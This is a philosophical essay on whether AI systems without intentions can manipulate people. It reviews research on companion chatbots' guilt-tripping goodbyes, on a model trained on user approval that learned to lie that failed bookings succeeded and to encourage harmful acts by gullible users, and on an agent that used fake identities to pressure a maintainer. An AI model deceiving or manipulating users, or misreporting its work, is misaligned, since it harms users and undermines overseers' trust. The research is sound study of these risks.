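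This theory has the same structure as the explanatory condition, and it is encouraging for Pepp and colleagues because "deceive", a word we usually connect with intentions, seems to have a good use without them. But biologists may be using the word in a technical sense. Artiga and Paternotte quote two who say that animal deception has the effects of deception "without necessarily having the cognitive underpinnings that we would require" in humans. If the sense is technical, the comparison supports introducing a technical sense of "manipulate", but it doesn't show that the ordinary word already applies to machines.

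On Pepp and colleagues' theory, the orchid probably doesn't manipulate the wasp, because a wasp may have no rational decision-making to bypass. The orchid's lack of intention isn't the reason, and its scent does meet the theory's explanatory condition. To test the theory, we need an example of a plant that influences people, since people can make rational decisions.

Suppose a houseplant's leaves droop in a way that resembles a sad face. Owners feel sorry for it, water it first and give cuttings to their friends. Over two centuries the saddest-looking plants spread, although no one bred them for their looks, and people now spend far more on them than they would on reflection. The droop is there because it makes people feel pity, and the pity gets them to do things they would not rationally choose. By the two requirements, the plant is manipulating its owners. Some readers will accept this,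 but those who find it absurd have a reason to think that the requirements are not sufficient.

Pepp and colleagues could limit their theory to things that learn, which would exclude the plant and keep the Instagram algorithm. But training and selection explain behaviour in much the same way, because in both, variants that have a certain effect become more common. It is hard to see why only training should produce manipulation, unless learning brings a system closer to having an aim of its own. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention would say that learning matters for that reason.

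### Three histories of one sentence

Suppose three companion chatbots all say "You're leaving already? I'll be alone", and users react to all three in the same way. A designer wrote the first chatbot's line because she expected it to make users feel guilty and stay. Almost every theory implies that she is manipulating them. The line also meets the explanatory condition, since she put it there for its effect. But it doesn't follow that the chatbot is a manipulator. When a letter is manipulative, we call the person who wrote it the manipulator. Pepp and colleagues therefore need a further step to get from "the algorithm's behaviour is manipulative" to "the algorithm is the manipulator". They take that step in the Instagram example because no human fills the role of manipulator, but it may be that nothing does.

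The designer might instead have written the line only to make the character believable, in which case the explanatory condition isn't met at first. But if the company notices six months later that the line lengthens conversations, and keeps it for that reason, the effect explains why the line is still there. The same sentence has become manipulative although nobody has changed the software. Similarly, a person can keep using a phrase for a worse reason than the one she started with.

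The second chatbot learned its reproach from training on conversation length, as in the original farewell case. The explanatory condition seems to fit this version best, but the score rewarded long conversations however the chatbot got them. Suppose the chatbot also learned to mention storm warnings to users who were about to drive home. The same training would reinforce these warnings because they also kept users talking, but a storm warning gives a user a good reason to stay. It is therefore unclear whether the reproach is there because it bypasses people's reason or only because it lengthens conversations.

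The reasonable answer is that it can be both. If the reproach lengthened conversations by making users feel guilty, guilt is part of the explanation for why the chatbot learned the line, because the line would not have scored well without it. This can be true even if nothing inside the chatbot represents guilt. The storm warning scored the same but has a different explanation. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, however, the chatbot intended to cause guilt only if its own model of the situation included guilt as a link between the reproach and longer conversations. To apply the explanatory condition, an investigator would study the users whose conversations trained the chatbot and ask whether those who stayed had felt guilty.

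Judging whether the chatbot manipulated its users also requires deciding whether the guilt it caused bypassed their reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about wanting to do something seriously immoral. Guilt can draw a person's attention to a reason she was ignoring. If the chatbot really would be lonely, its line might be a fair appeal to the user's sympathy. The complaint in the farewell case depends partly on the assumption that the chatbot would not be lonely.

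The third chatbot's model was trained only to predict text, and no one has scored its conversations. It produces the line because people in novels and messages say such things when someone leaves. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour from human writing in this way, and that developers have trouble filtering it out because it can be subtle. The line's effect on users did not make the model more likely to produce it, so the line fails the explanatory condition. This user therefore hasn't been manipulated, even though she feels as guilty as the others and stays as long.

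Pepp and colleagues could try to include this case by tracing the explanation further back. People say clinging things partly because they work. A man who gets an extra hour of company by saying "I'll be alone" will probably say it again, and eventually someone puts a man like him in a novel. But if such a distant effect can count, Daniel's stranger may count too. Human faces presumably have some of their features because those features attracted people's ancestors before they had time to think, so a face's tendency to arouse desire would be a distant part of the explanation for how it looks. Limiting the explanatory condition to fairly direct explanations would exclude the stranger, but it would also exclude the copied line.

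Artiga and Paternotte face a similar problem with deceptive traits in nature, since predators and prey keep adapting to one another and few tricks last long. They adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a trait's function depends on what has kept it going recently, and they accept that there is no principled way to say how recently. On this approach, the copied line would acquire a function if the company kept the model because of its usage figures, though it would be hard to say exactly when the chatbot began to manipulate people.

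### Four dimensions of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can differ:

- *Incentives.* A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score in training.
- *Intent.* A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about its having a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the designers.
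- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm.* This is usually a matter of whether she would have been better off without the influence.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with the incentive may never learn the behaviour that would be rewarded, and a system with random weights could, by extraordinary coincidence, output exactly the right words to manipulate someone.

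Carroll and colleagues see problems with requiring intent, since nobody agrees on how to measure it, but they also think a definition without it would be too broad. For example, systems in training sometimes try actions at random, and the results are scored. Suppose a chatbot reproaches a user at random, and the reproach is covert, harmful and of a kind that training would reward. It would count as manipulation on the other three dimensions, however strictly one applied them, yet it looks like an accident.

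The explanatory condition solves this problem without reference to intent. A behaviour is incentivised if it *would* be rewarded, but it meets the explanatory condition only if it is there because it *has* been rewarded, or because someone expected it to be. The first random reproach doesn't meet this condition, but the thousandth does, because training has by then made such reproaches common. So a definition can exclude accidents like the first reproach without requiring a planning process.

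Carroll and colleagues' view of covertness is harder to accept. They think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and doesn't agree has been coerced. The user in the farewell case may fit neither description. She can see that the message is making her feel guilty, and she resents it, but she can still close the app. Wood's definition of coercion, which Carroll and colleagues cite, requires that the victim have only one acceptable option left. Klenk grants that covertness would neatly distinguish manipulation from coercion, but he gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it can be manipulative even when the target recognizes it.

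Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A social media feed could be compared with a competitor's feed, posts in date order, or no social media at all, and the answer may depend on the choice. Influence can also be a system's purpose. A program that orders maths exercises is useful only because it has an incentive to change what its students believe.

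### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, ignores both what is inside the system and how it got there. On his definition, a statement by an AI system is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if:

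- she has been shown all the publicly available information that is relevant to the choice; and
- she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

She doesn't have to draw the right conclusions or reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them with real people. The researchers would compare what people do unprompted, what they do after reading the system's output, and what they endorse after being informed and having time to reflect. He concedes that this would take thousands of hours for even one model.

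Without the reproach, the user in the farewell case would have gone to bed. To apply the test, we would show her what is publicly known about how companies train companions and how late nights affect people, and give her time to think. If she then thought staying had been the worse choice in her circumstances, the reproach was manipulative. It was not manipulative if she had been unable to sleep anyway and was glad of the conversation.

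Tarsney leaves out mental states because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and because the answer makes little difference to the danger. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is a threat "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also avoids judging people's choices by an outside standard of what is good for them, because such a standard would allow a system to manipulate people into whatever its developers thought best.

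Tarsney objects to a definition he attributes to Carroll and colleagues, on which a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. He says a system's behaviour might be too incoherent to suggest any aim and still push people consistently in one direction. His objection to definitions that refer to bypassing reason, which also applies to Pepp and colleagues, is that someone may follow a reliable system's advice without thinking about it and be led to a wise choice. He thinks we should look at where people end up rather than how they got there.

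A drawback of Tarsney's definition is that it can count honest mistakes as manipulation. Suppose a hiking app with a faulty sensor forecasts a dry afternoon, although every other forecast correctly predicts a storm. A woman reads the app's forecast and sets out, but she would have stayed at home if she had seen the other forecasts and thought about them. Under Tarsney's definition, the app's forecast was manipulative with respect to her choice, though in ordinary speech we would just call it wrong. He accepts that his standards cover behaviour we wouldn't call manipulative in a human, because he thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do. His own summary term, "misleadingness", describes his concept better than "manipulation" does.

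His test can also be too lenient. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot with its users' sleep quality as the reward, and the chatbot learns to say "I'll be so sad if you're still awake at midnight". A user who would otherwise have stayed up feels guilty and goes to bed, and on reflection she agrees that this was the better choice. For Pepp and colleagues, the line is manipulative because the chatbot uses it for the guilt it causes. For Tarsney, it doesn't manipulate her into going to bed, though it may be deceptive about whether the chatbot can be sad.

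The table compares these cases on the assumption that the software intends nothing and that the user in the farewell case would, on reflection, have preferred to leave.

| Case | Theories that require an intention | Pepp and colleagues | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer writes the reproach to keep users | The designer manipulates her | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Training on conversation length produces it | The chatbot doesn't manipulate her, though the company might | Manipulative | Manipulative |
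| The model copies it from human text | The chatbot doesn't manipulate her | Not manipulative, unless distant explanations count | Manipulative |
| A faulty sensor leads to a wrong forecast | Nobody manipulates her | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Training on sleep produces a reproach she is glad of | The chatbot doesn't manipulate her, though the company might | Manipulative | Not manipulative |

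### Describing the concept or changing it

Whether these results count against a theory depends on what the theory is for. Pepp and colleagues consider three strategies in *Manipulative Machines*. The conservative strategy is to slightly adjust existing influence-centred theories so that "the software manipulated her" is true in the ordinary sense. On the dismissive strategy, it matters little whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings with them. The ameliorative strategy, which they tentatively prefer, is to change the concept of manipulation so that it deals better with machines.

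The cases above are a problem for the conservative strategy. If the explanatory condition described what people already mean by "manipulation", they should find it natural to say that the sad-looking houseplant manipulates its owners. They should also see a clear difference between the trained reproach and the copied one, but a user who felt guilty would probably say the same thing about both.

The dismissive strategy works well enough for a driver who says that her satnav "thinks" she is on the motorway, because everyone understands her and it doesn't matter whether satnavs think. But the user in the farewell case is making a complaint. If the complaint is justified only because that description of the software is useful, the company can reply that it finds a different description more useful.

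The ameliorative strategy starts from what we need the concept of manipulation for. The Cardiff University post argues that seemingly manipulative algorithms seriously threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and that we want to prevent the harm and know who should answer for it. Looking for an engineer's intention doesn't help investigators when the engineer had none. Under the revised concept, they can identify the algorithm as the manipulator and then ask what precautions the company took.

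The word "discrimination" has already changed in this way. It once suggested deliberate unfairness, but many people now also use it for a rule that excludes far more women than men without anyone intending it to, such as a minimum height for a job. The wider use has helped people notice unfairness that was easy to miss. But we often call the unintended kind "indirect", and we don't usually say the height rule is a discriminator in the way a bigoted manager is.

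One objection is that the strategy changes the meaning of the user's question. She wanted to know whether the chatbot manipulated her, and the answer is that it did, but only in a new sense of the word. Her friends will understand the word in its old sense, which suggests that something intended to exploit her. Another objection is that the company has a duty to take precautions whether or not its algorithm is a manipulator. Similarly, a hotel has to repair a loose stair carpet because someone could trip on it, even though the carpet has no intentions.

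### The strongest case for requiring an intention

The most serious worry about defining manipulation without intention is that the term will cover almost any design that works. Fire alarms are harsh because a harsh noise gets people moving before they think. Parents sing the lullabies that send children to sleep. Even the radio song that makes a listener feel guilty about her mother, which seemed so different from the chatbot, may meet both requirements. If the station drops songs when listeners switch off, this one may still be on the air because guilt keeps people listening. If all these things are manipulative, calling a product manipulative means little more than that it affects people without giving them an argument.

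Theories that require an intention can explain why "manipulation" is normally an accusation. A woman who learns that her brother cried on purpose to make her stay resents being treated as something to operate, as well as losing the evening. The explanatory condition was meant to capture this difference without referring to his attitude, but a baby's crying suggests that it doesn't. Suppose a baby has learned to cry when her father leaves the room, because crying brings him back, and he now spends an hour by her cot every night that he would rather spend asleep. Her crying persists because of its effect on him, and he may respond before he has thought about it. He might decide to change the routine, but he has no reason to resent her as the woman resents her brother.

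Pepp and colleagues could reply that manipulation doesn't have to be something a person can resent, just as Klenk denies that it is always wrong. But this weakens their reason for revising the concept, that "manipulation" marks influences someone may have to answer for. Their wider concept includes what the baby and the houseplant do, so if "manipulation" is still an accusation, it applies to them too, and if it isn't, the company has less reason to worry about the label.

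They could avoid some of this by adding Tarsney's test to their own. An influence would then be manipulative only if it bypassed people's reason, was there because it did so, and moved them away from what they would endorse on reflection. The fire alarm would no longer count, since people are glad to have got out of a burning building. The companion that sends people to bed and the faulty forecast wouldn't count either. The reproach that came from training on conversation length would still count, as would the sad-looking houseplant and the chocolate by the till that no shopkeeper planned. Someone like Wood, who already thinks markets can manipulate people, may be happy with that result. The baby remains a problem if her father would, on reflection, prefer to let her cry.

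Many philosophers still define manipulation by what the influencer is doing. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's theory as the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. Pepp and colleagues would revise the concept to fit algorithms without intentions, but Graff (November 2025) argues that it is a mistake to analyse the problem as manipulation at all.

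*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* distinguishes manipulative behaviour from the manipulated behaviour of the person affected, and counts behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. The user could then truthfully say that she had been manipulated without claiming that anything had manipulated her. But it is difficult to identify the injustice without appealing to manipulation. If keeping her for twenty minutes was unjust only because she stayed out of guilt and not for a reason, we need to know why that is unjust, and "because it is manipulative" would be circular.

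Graff's focus on a user's own reasons has one clear advantage over the explanatory condition. One chatbot might learn from novels to reproach a user who tries to leave, while another learns it from training on conversation length. Their users have nearly the same grievance, that something other than a reason of their own kept them from leaving. Yet Pepp and colleagues have to conclude that only one of them was manipulated, because of a difference in training that neither could have noticed.

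## What do studies of real systems and of public judgement show?

Researchers who train a chatbot themselves can find out how it came to say something, which its users cannot see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further on whether users liked its replies, so they could compare its behaviour before and after.

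### Training a model on users' approval

Williams and colleagues had other language models play the users and rate the replies thumbs up or thumbs down, and used those ratings as the score in training. They repeated this cycle in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and questions about politics.

The model behaved well almost everywhere at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved of encouragement. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. They tended to give a thumbs down when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

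Most real users would probably not reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population in the therapy setting. Some users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and approved of sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. A test of such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including no gullible ones. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

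This is good evidence that a trained system can come close to meeting the explanatory condition, which requires a behaviour to exist partly because of its manipulative influence. The harmful replies were rare before training and became common because they earned approval. It is less clear that they earned it by bypassing anyone's reason. In the therapy setting, the user had already said she wanted to do something harmful, and the model got a thumbs up for agreeing with her, which is more like flattery than a guilt trip.

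The setting with risky choices is closer to manipulation. Those users were undecided, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users more likely to go ahead. But Williams and colleagues made the harmful choice lead to a pleasant experience, which they admit is unrealistic.

A simulated user also cannot show how a real person would react. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a few real people give this kind of feedback, since a model can learn in training to identify them. They seem right about what training would reward, but their argument doesn't show how often a company's training produces such behaviour. They got similar results with other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

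The researchers only partly succeeded in preventing the behaviour. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings. It learned instead to steer users away from booking, because the filter had not changed what earned approval.

### Goodbyes in commercial companion apps

Williams and colleagues knew how their model had learned its behaviour but not how people would respond to it. With commercial companions, outsiders can see the behaviour but not the training. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, hold 200 short conversations on each of six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and judged these shares to be manipulative:

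- PolyBuzz: 59 per cent
- Talkie: 57 per cent
- Replika: 31 per cent
- Character.ai: 26.5 per cent
- Chai: 13.5 per cent
- Flourish: 0 per cent

Their main average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, a well-being app they included in the study as a contrast. Including Flourish would lower the average to about 31 per cent. Roughly a third of the manipulative replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, as the reproach in the farewell case does.

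In records from three chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones. The people most exposed to these replies are therefore probably those who already talk to their companions the most.

The audit shows that companions often produce such replies, but not why. De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish supports the view that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. They leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect. A commercial motive doesn't explain the differences between the other apps very well. Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertisements and sold extras, but Chai's replies were manipulative less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz's.

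Some of the replies may have more to do with the character being played than with keeping users. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. If one of these was a jealous boyfriend, his refusal to let the user go might reflect what his creator wanted from the story. One reply in the audit began "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", which reads like a stage direction. To find out whether the explanatory condition applies, an investigator would need the company's records, or two versions of the same model, only one of them trained on conversation length.

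Tests of general-purpose models have the same limitation. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with 660 prompts meant to provoke "dark patterns", design tricks that get users to act against their own intentions. Three language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of conversations on average, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

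The prompts were designed to bring out bad behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. One of the six categories is willingness to produce harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime, which needn't involve manipulating the user. The category closest to the farewell case is "user retention", which covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It appeared in 77 per cent of the conversations meant to elicit it. But no human users took part, so the test could not show whether these replies would have kept anyone talking.

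Kran and colleagues' method also can't support their claim that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". GPT-4 showed this kind of bias in 64 per cent of the relevant conversations, against 1 per cent for Mistral 7B. But a model might favour its maker without being designed to, because its training text contained a lot of the maker's publicity.

### Do the replies influence people?

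To measure the effect of manipulative goodbyes, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a more neutral farewell, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

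| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs her | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs her by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

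People stayed longer after every manipulative reply than after the friendly farewell. But the farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer, and that alone may explain some of the difference. A better comparison would have included an innocent question, such as whether the participant had plans for the evening.

The reproach added 27 seconds on average, much less than the twenty minutes in the farewell case, and guilt did not explain the increase. Participants reported their guilt, curiosity and anger, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Only curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra activity. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter after one short conversation, so the result may not apply to someone who has talked to her companion every night for a year. Another of their experiments, with 1,160 people, found no difference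 between chats of five and fifteen minutes, but it used only the reply about having one more thing to say.

Participants who stayed longer had not always given in. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. One told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which suggests that they were mostly telling Jessie off.

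Jessie's most effective reply is also one of the hardest to classify. A friend who says at the door that she wants to tell us one more thing gives us a good reason to wait. The same words from Jessie give the participant a reason only if something worth hearing follows. The participants' polite replies are better evidence of an influence that bypasses reason. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later, perhaps because they were following rules of courtesy that make sense only towards someone with feelings.

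Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested influence on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support the policy. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

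In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they had given it only the goal.

The instruction made less difference to the participants. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the model with the instruction was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views or getting them to invest their own bonus. On supplements, the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences, while the one with the instruction reversed more preferences than either. Results also differed between countries, with India differing most from the other two.

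Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success in changing people's views. The model may have used these appeals when a participant was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that they backfire. Akbulut and colleagues tested many such correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few could be due to chance.

The comparison with cards also can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, because a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and call what they measured "persuasive efficacy". They also cite earlier experiments in which AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information. The study's results are therefore strong evidence that a model can influence people, but weaker evidence that it does so by bypassing their reason.

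### Signs of an aim

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason, but they didn't test for intention. They used a language model to identify and count the tactics in the text, so an appeal to guilt was included whether or not the model that wrote it intended anything.

The version in which Gemini had only a goal bears fairly directly on the question of intention. The researchers supplied an aim and left the means open, as the company did in the farewell case. The model used one of the tactics in about one reply in eleven. It may have chosen them as means to its goal, or it may just have written the way people usually argue about politics. Ward and colleagues' test, which secures an outcome in advance to see whether behaviour changes, could help distinguish these explanations. If a participant said early on that she already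 supported the policy, and the appeals to guilt then stopped, that would be some evidence that the model had used them to win her over.

Williams and colleagues looked for an aim in the written reasoning of one of their trained models. They had trained it without such reasoning, but now had it write some before each reply. With gullible users, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for them, and it was often willing to deceive them for their supposed benefit. It rarely wrote down a harmful motive without such an excuse. If we take this reasoning at face value, the model was manipulating users more for their supposed good than to exploit them.

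But Williams and colleagues doubt that the notes can be taken at face value. The model consistently found a justification for whatever training had rewarded, even when this meant misreading what the user had said. That suggests the justification came afterwards, so the notes may be poor evidence of what produced the advice. The model's different treatment of gullible users is more reliable evidence, since it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But a learned habit of responding to certain words could explain that too.

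Agents that carry out long tasks on their own may provide better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which an agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to approve its code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Choosing these means to reach a goal looks more like intention than producing a single reproachful sentence does, but the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

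### Do people think that robots lie, know and want?

People readily describe machines as if they had minds, whatever is going on inside them. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether 399 participants would ascribe an intention to deceive to a robot, judge that it had lied and blame it for lying. Kneer reports that the answer to all three questions was "a resounding yes".

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared a robot with both a human being and a company. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some, a dry season followed and many people fell ill. In others, heavy rain diluted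 the fertiliser and no one was harmed.

Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human being and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that participants might mean this only loosely, so they also offered other descriptions, such as "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants didn't prefer these weaker descriptions for the robot. But the story stated outright that Jarvis knew, so participants may just have been accepting what they had read.

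The question about desire is more informative, because the story did not say what Jarvis wanted. People were again about equally willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water in all three versions, but the average answer was below the middle of the scale in each. They treated the robot like the others mainly in doubting that it had wanted the harm. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis had polluted the water intentionally, but their summary of results covers only knowledge and desire, so we learn little from the experiment about how people ascribe intention.

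Surprisingly, when the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the firm, and less than they blamed the same robot when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people may be willing to blame a machine only when little is at stake, which would be a reason not to read too much into their answers to questions about robots in stories.

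People's judgements also depend on what a robot is deceptive about. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports an experiment in which 498 participants considered three kinds of deception. They found it most deceptive, and approved of it least, when a robot concealed an ability or internal state that it had. They found it less deceptive when a robot pretended to have a state that it lacked, as a chatbot that cannot be lonely does when it says "I'll be alone".

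In the June 2025 experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people read an exchange and rated it. They rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. The reproach "You're leaving already?" had few other effects on their ratings. It made them somewhat more inclined to hold the company liable (an average of 66 out of 100, against 58 for the ordinary farewell), but no more likely to think the company deserved to be sued (about 16 for both). The reply about having one more thing to say kept people longest in the earlier experiment, yet here it didn't significantly raise either of these ratings, or the wish to quit or to warn others.

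These ratings show that people can see a message as manipulative and still not want anyone punished for it. They don't show whether people regard the company, the chatbot or nobody as the manipulator.

After the experiment with Jessie, some participants discussed it on Reddit. One said the chatbot reminded them of a former girlfriend, and others called it "clingy" and "possessive". People use such words to describe a person's character, but they also use them for characters in films without believing that those characters exist.

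### What such judgements can settle

Ordinary judgements are evidence about what "manipulate" means, since its meaning depends on how speakers use it. But they cannot show whether a chatbot has intentions, which depends on the chatbot and on what an intention is. For example, English speakers in the seventeenth century called whales fish, which is good evidence that the word then covered whales but could not show that whales had gills.

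The judgements are hard to interpret even as evidence about meaning. Suppose most people say that the companion in the farewell case manipulated the user. They may have a concept of manipulation that requires no intention, or they may have one that does and assume that the chatbot had an intention. Kneer's results make the second explanation a serious possibility. His participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, so they could say it lied without stretching the word to cover a robot without intentions.

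An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying what people believe about the software. Researchers could tell some participants that the chatbot had planned its reproach to keep the user from leaving, and others that it had no plans or aims. They would also have to ask whether participants believed what they were told, since people may still imagine a mind behind the words. If participants who believed the chatbot had no aims still said it had manipulated the user, this would support theories on which manipulation needs no intention.

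The same approach could test whether the explanatory condition is part of the ordinary concept of manipulation. All participants would read the same reproach, but some would learn that the chatbot had copied it from novels, and others that training had reinforced it because it kept users talking. If both groups judged the reproach equally manipulative, the condition would probably not be part of that concept. None of the experiments described here varied the software's history.

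Someone who follows Dennett might object that ascriptions tell us more than this. If millions of users can predict a companion's behaviour by assuming that it wants them to stay, their success is, on his view, evidence that it does. But the studies of public judgement didn't measure predictive success. They asked people to judge a short story or a single exchange, and gave them no further behaviour to predict.

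Stuart and Kneer accept that people's willingness to blame machines doesn't show that machines deserve it. They think this willingness is worth studying anyway, partly because blame is a social practice. If enough people come to blame machines, they argue, this will eventually have moral and legal significance. That may be true, since legislators and companies respond to what people think, but blame can have serious consequences and still be mistaken. For example, a village that blames a widow for a failed harvest may drive her out of her home even though she didn't cause the failure.

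## If nobody intended the influence, is anyone wronged, and who answers for it?

A woman who complains that her brother manipulated her usually means that he left her worse off, that he did something she had a right to object to, and that he deserves blame. If he set out to exploit her guilt, his intention connects these judgements, so nobody has to argue for them separately. Without an intention, one can be true when another is false. A new bakery can ruin the old one by selling better bread, which harms the old baker without wronging him. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her even if it never affects her life. A man who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, mistaking it for his identical one, has taken something the stranger had a right to keep, but hardly anyone would blame him.

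The reproach in the farewell case harmed the user slightly, because it kept her awake twenty minutes longer. Whether anyone wronged her depends on what makes manipulation wrong, and philosophers disagree about that even when the manipulator is a person.

### What makes manipulation wrong

Harm can make manipulation worse without being the only thing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. In its example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has probably done her good and may have been right to act, but an honest way of helping her would still have been better.

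The user loses the same amount of sleep whether or not anyone intended it, so the harm doesn't depend on intention. But harm alone doesn't show that she was wronged, since a thunderstorm could have kept her awake just as long without wronging her.

A more common answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target. She adds that people who value their autonomy wouldn't refuse all manipulation, because courtship often involves some. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that a person with false beliefs is less able to achieve the aims she has chosen for herself. The user pressed the keys herself, but if she half believed that closing the app would leave someone on their own, she misunderstood her options.

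This loss also occurs when nobody intended it, because it consists in how she came to decide. But tiredness and grief also make people decide badly, and neither wrongs anyone. To show that someone wronged her, a defender of the autonomy account has to add that somebody had a duty not to interfere with her decision in this way.

On a third view, manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers" and don't mind if the reasons are bad. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator takes over someone's capacity to respond to reasons and makes it serve his own ends. Both descriptions fit the brother well, but they don't fit a chatbot that has no ends and owes nobody respect.

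The company does owe its customers respect, though, and people can show disrespect without intending harm. A landlord who never has the boiler inspected treats his tenants' safety as not worth an afternoon of his time, even though he doesn't want to poison them. A company that never asks how its product keeps people talking may treat its users' decisions similarly. So there can be disrespect without an intention to manipulate, provided that some person or organisation was indifferent when it should have cared. This wrong would differ from the brother's and would usually be less serious.

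Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, a view the encyclopedia calls radical. Her view can cover unintended influence, because people can infringe some rights by accident, as the man with the umbrella did. If customers have a right not to be misled by a product about what it is, the words "I'll be alone" may infringe it even though nobody meant to mislead them. Her critics want her to show that every case of wrongful manipulation infringes such a right, and that nobody has invented the right to fit the case.

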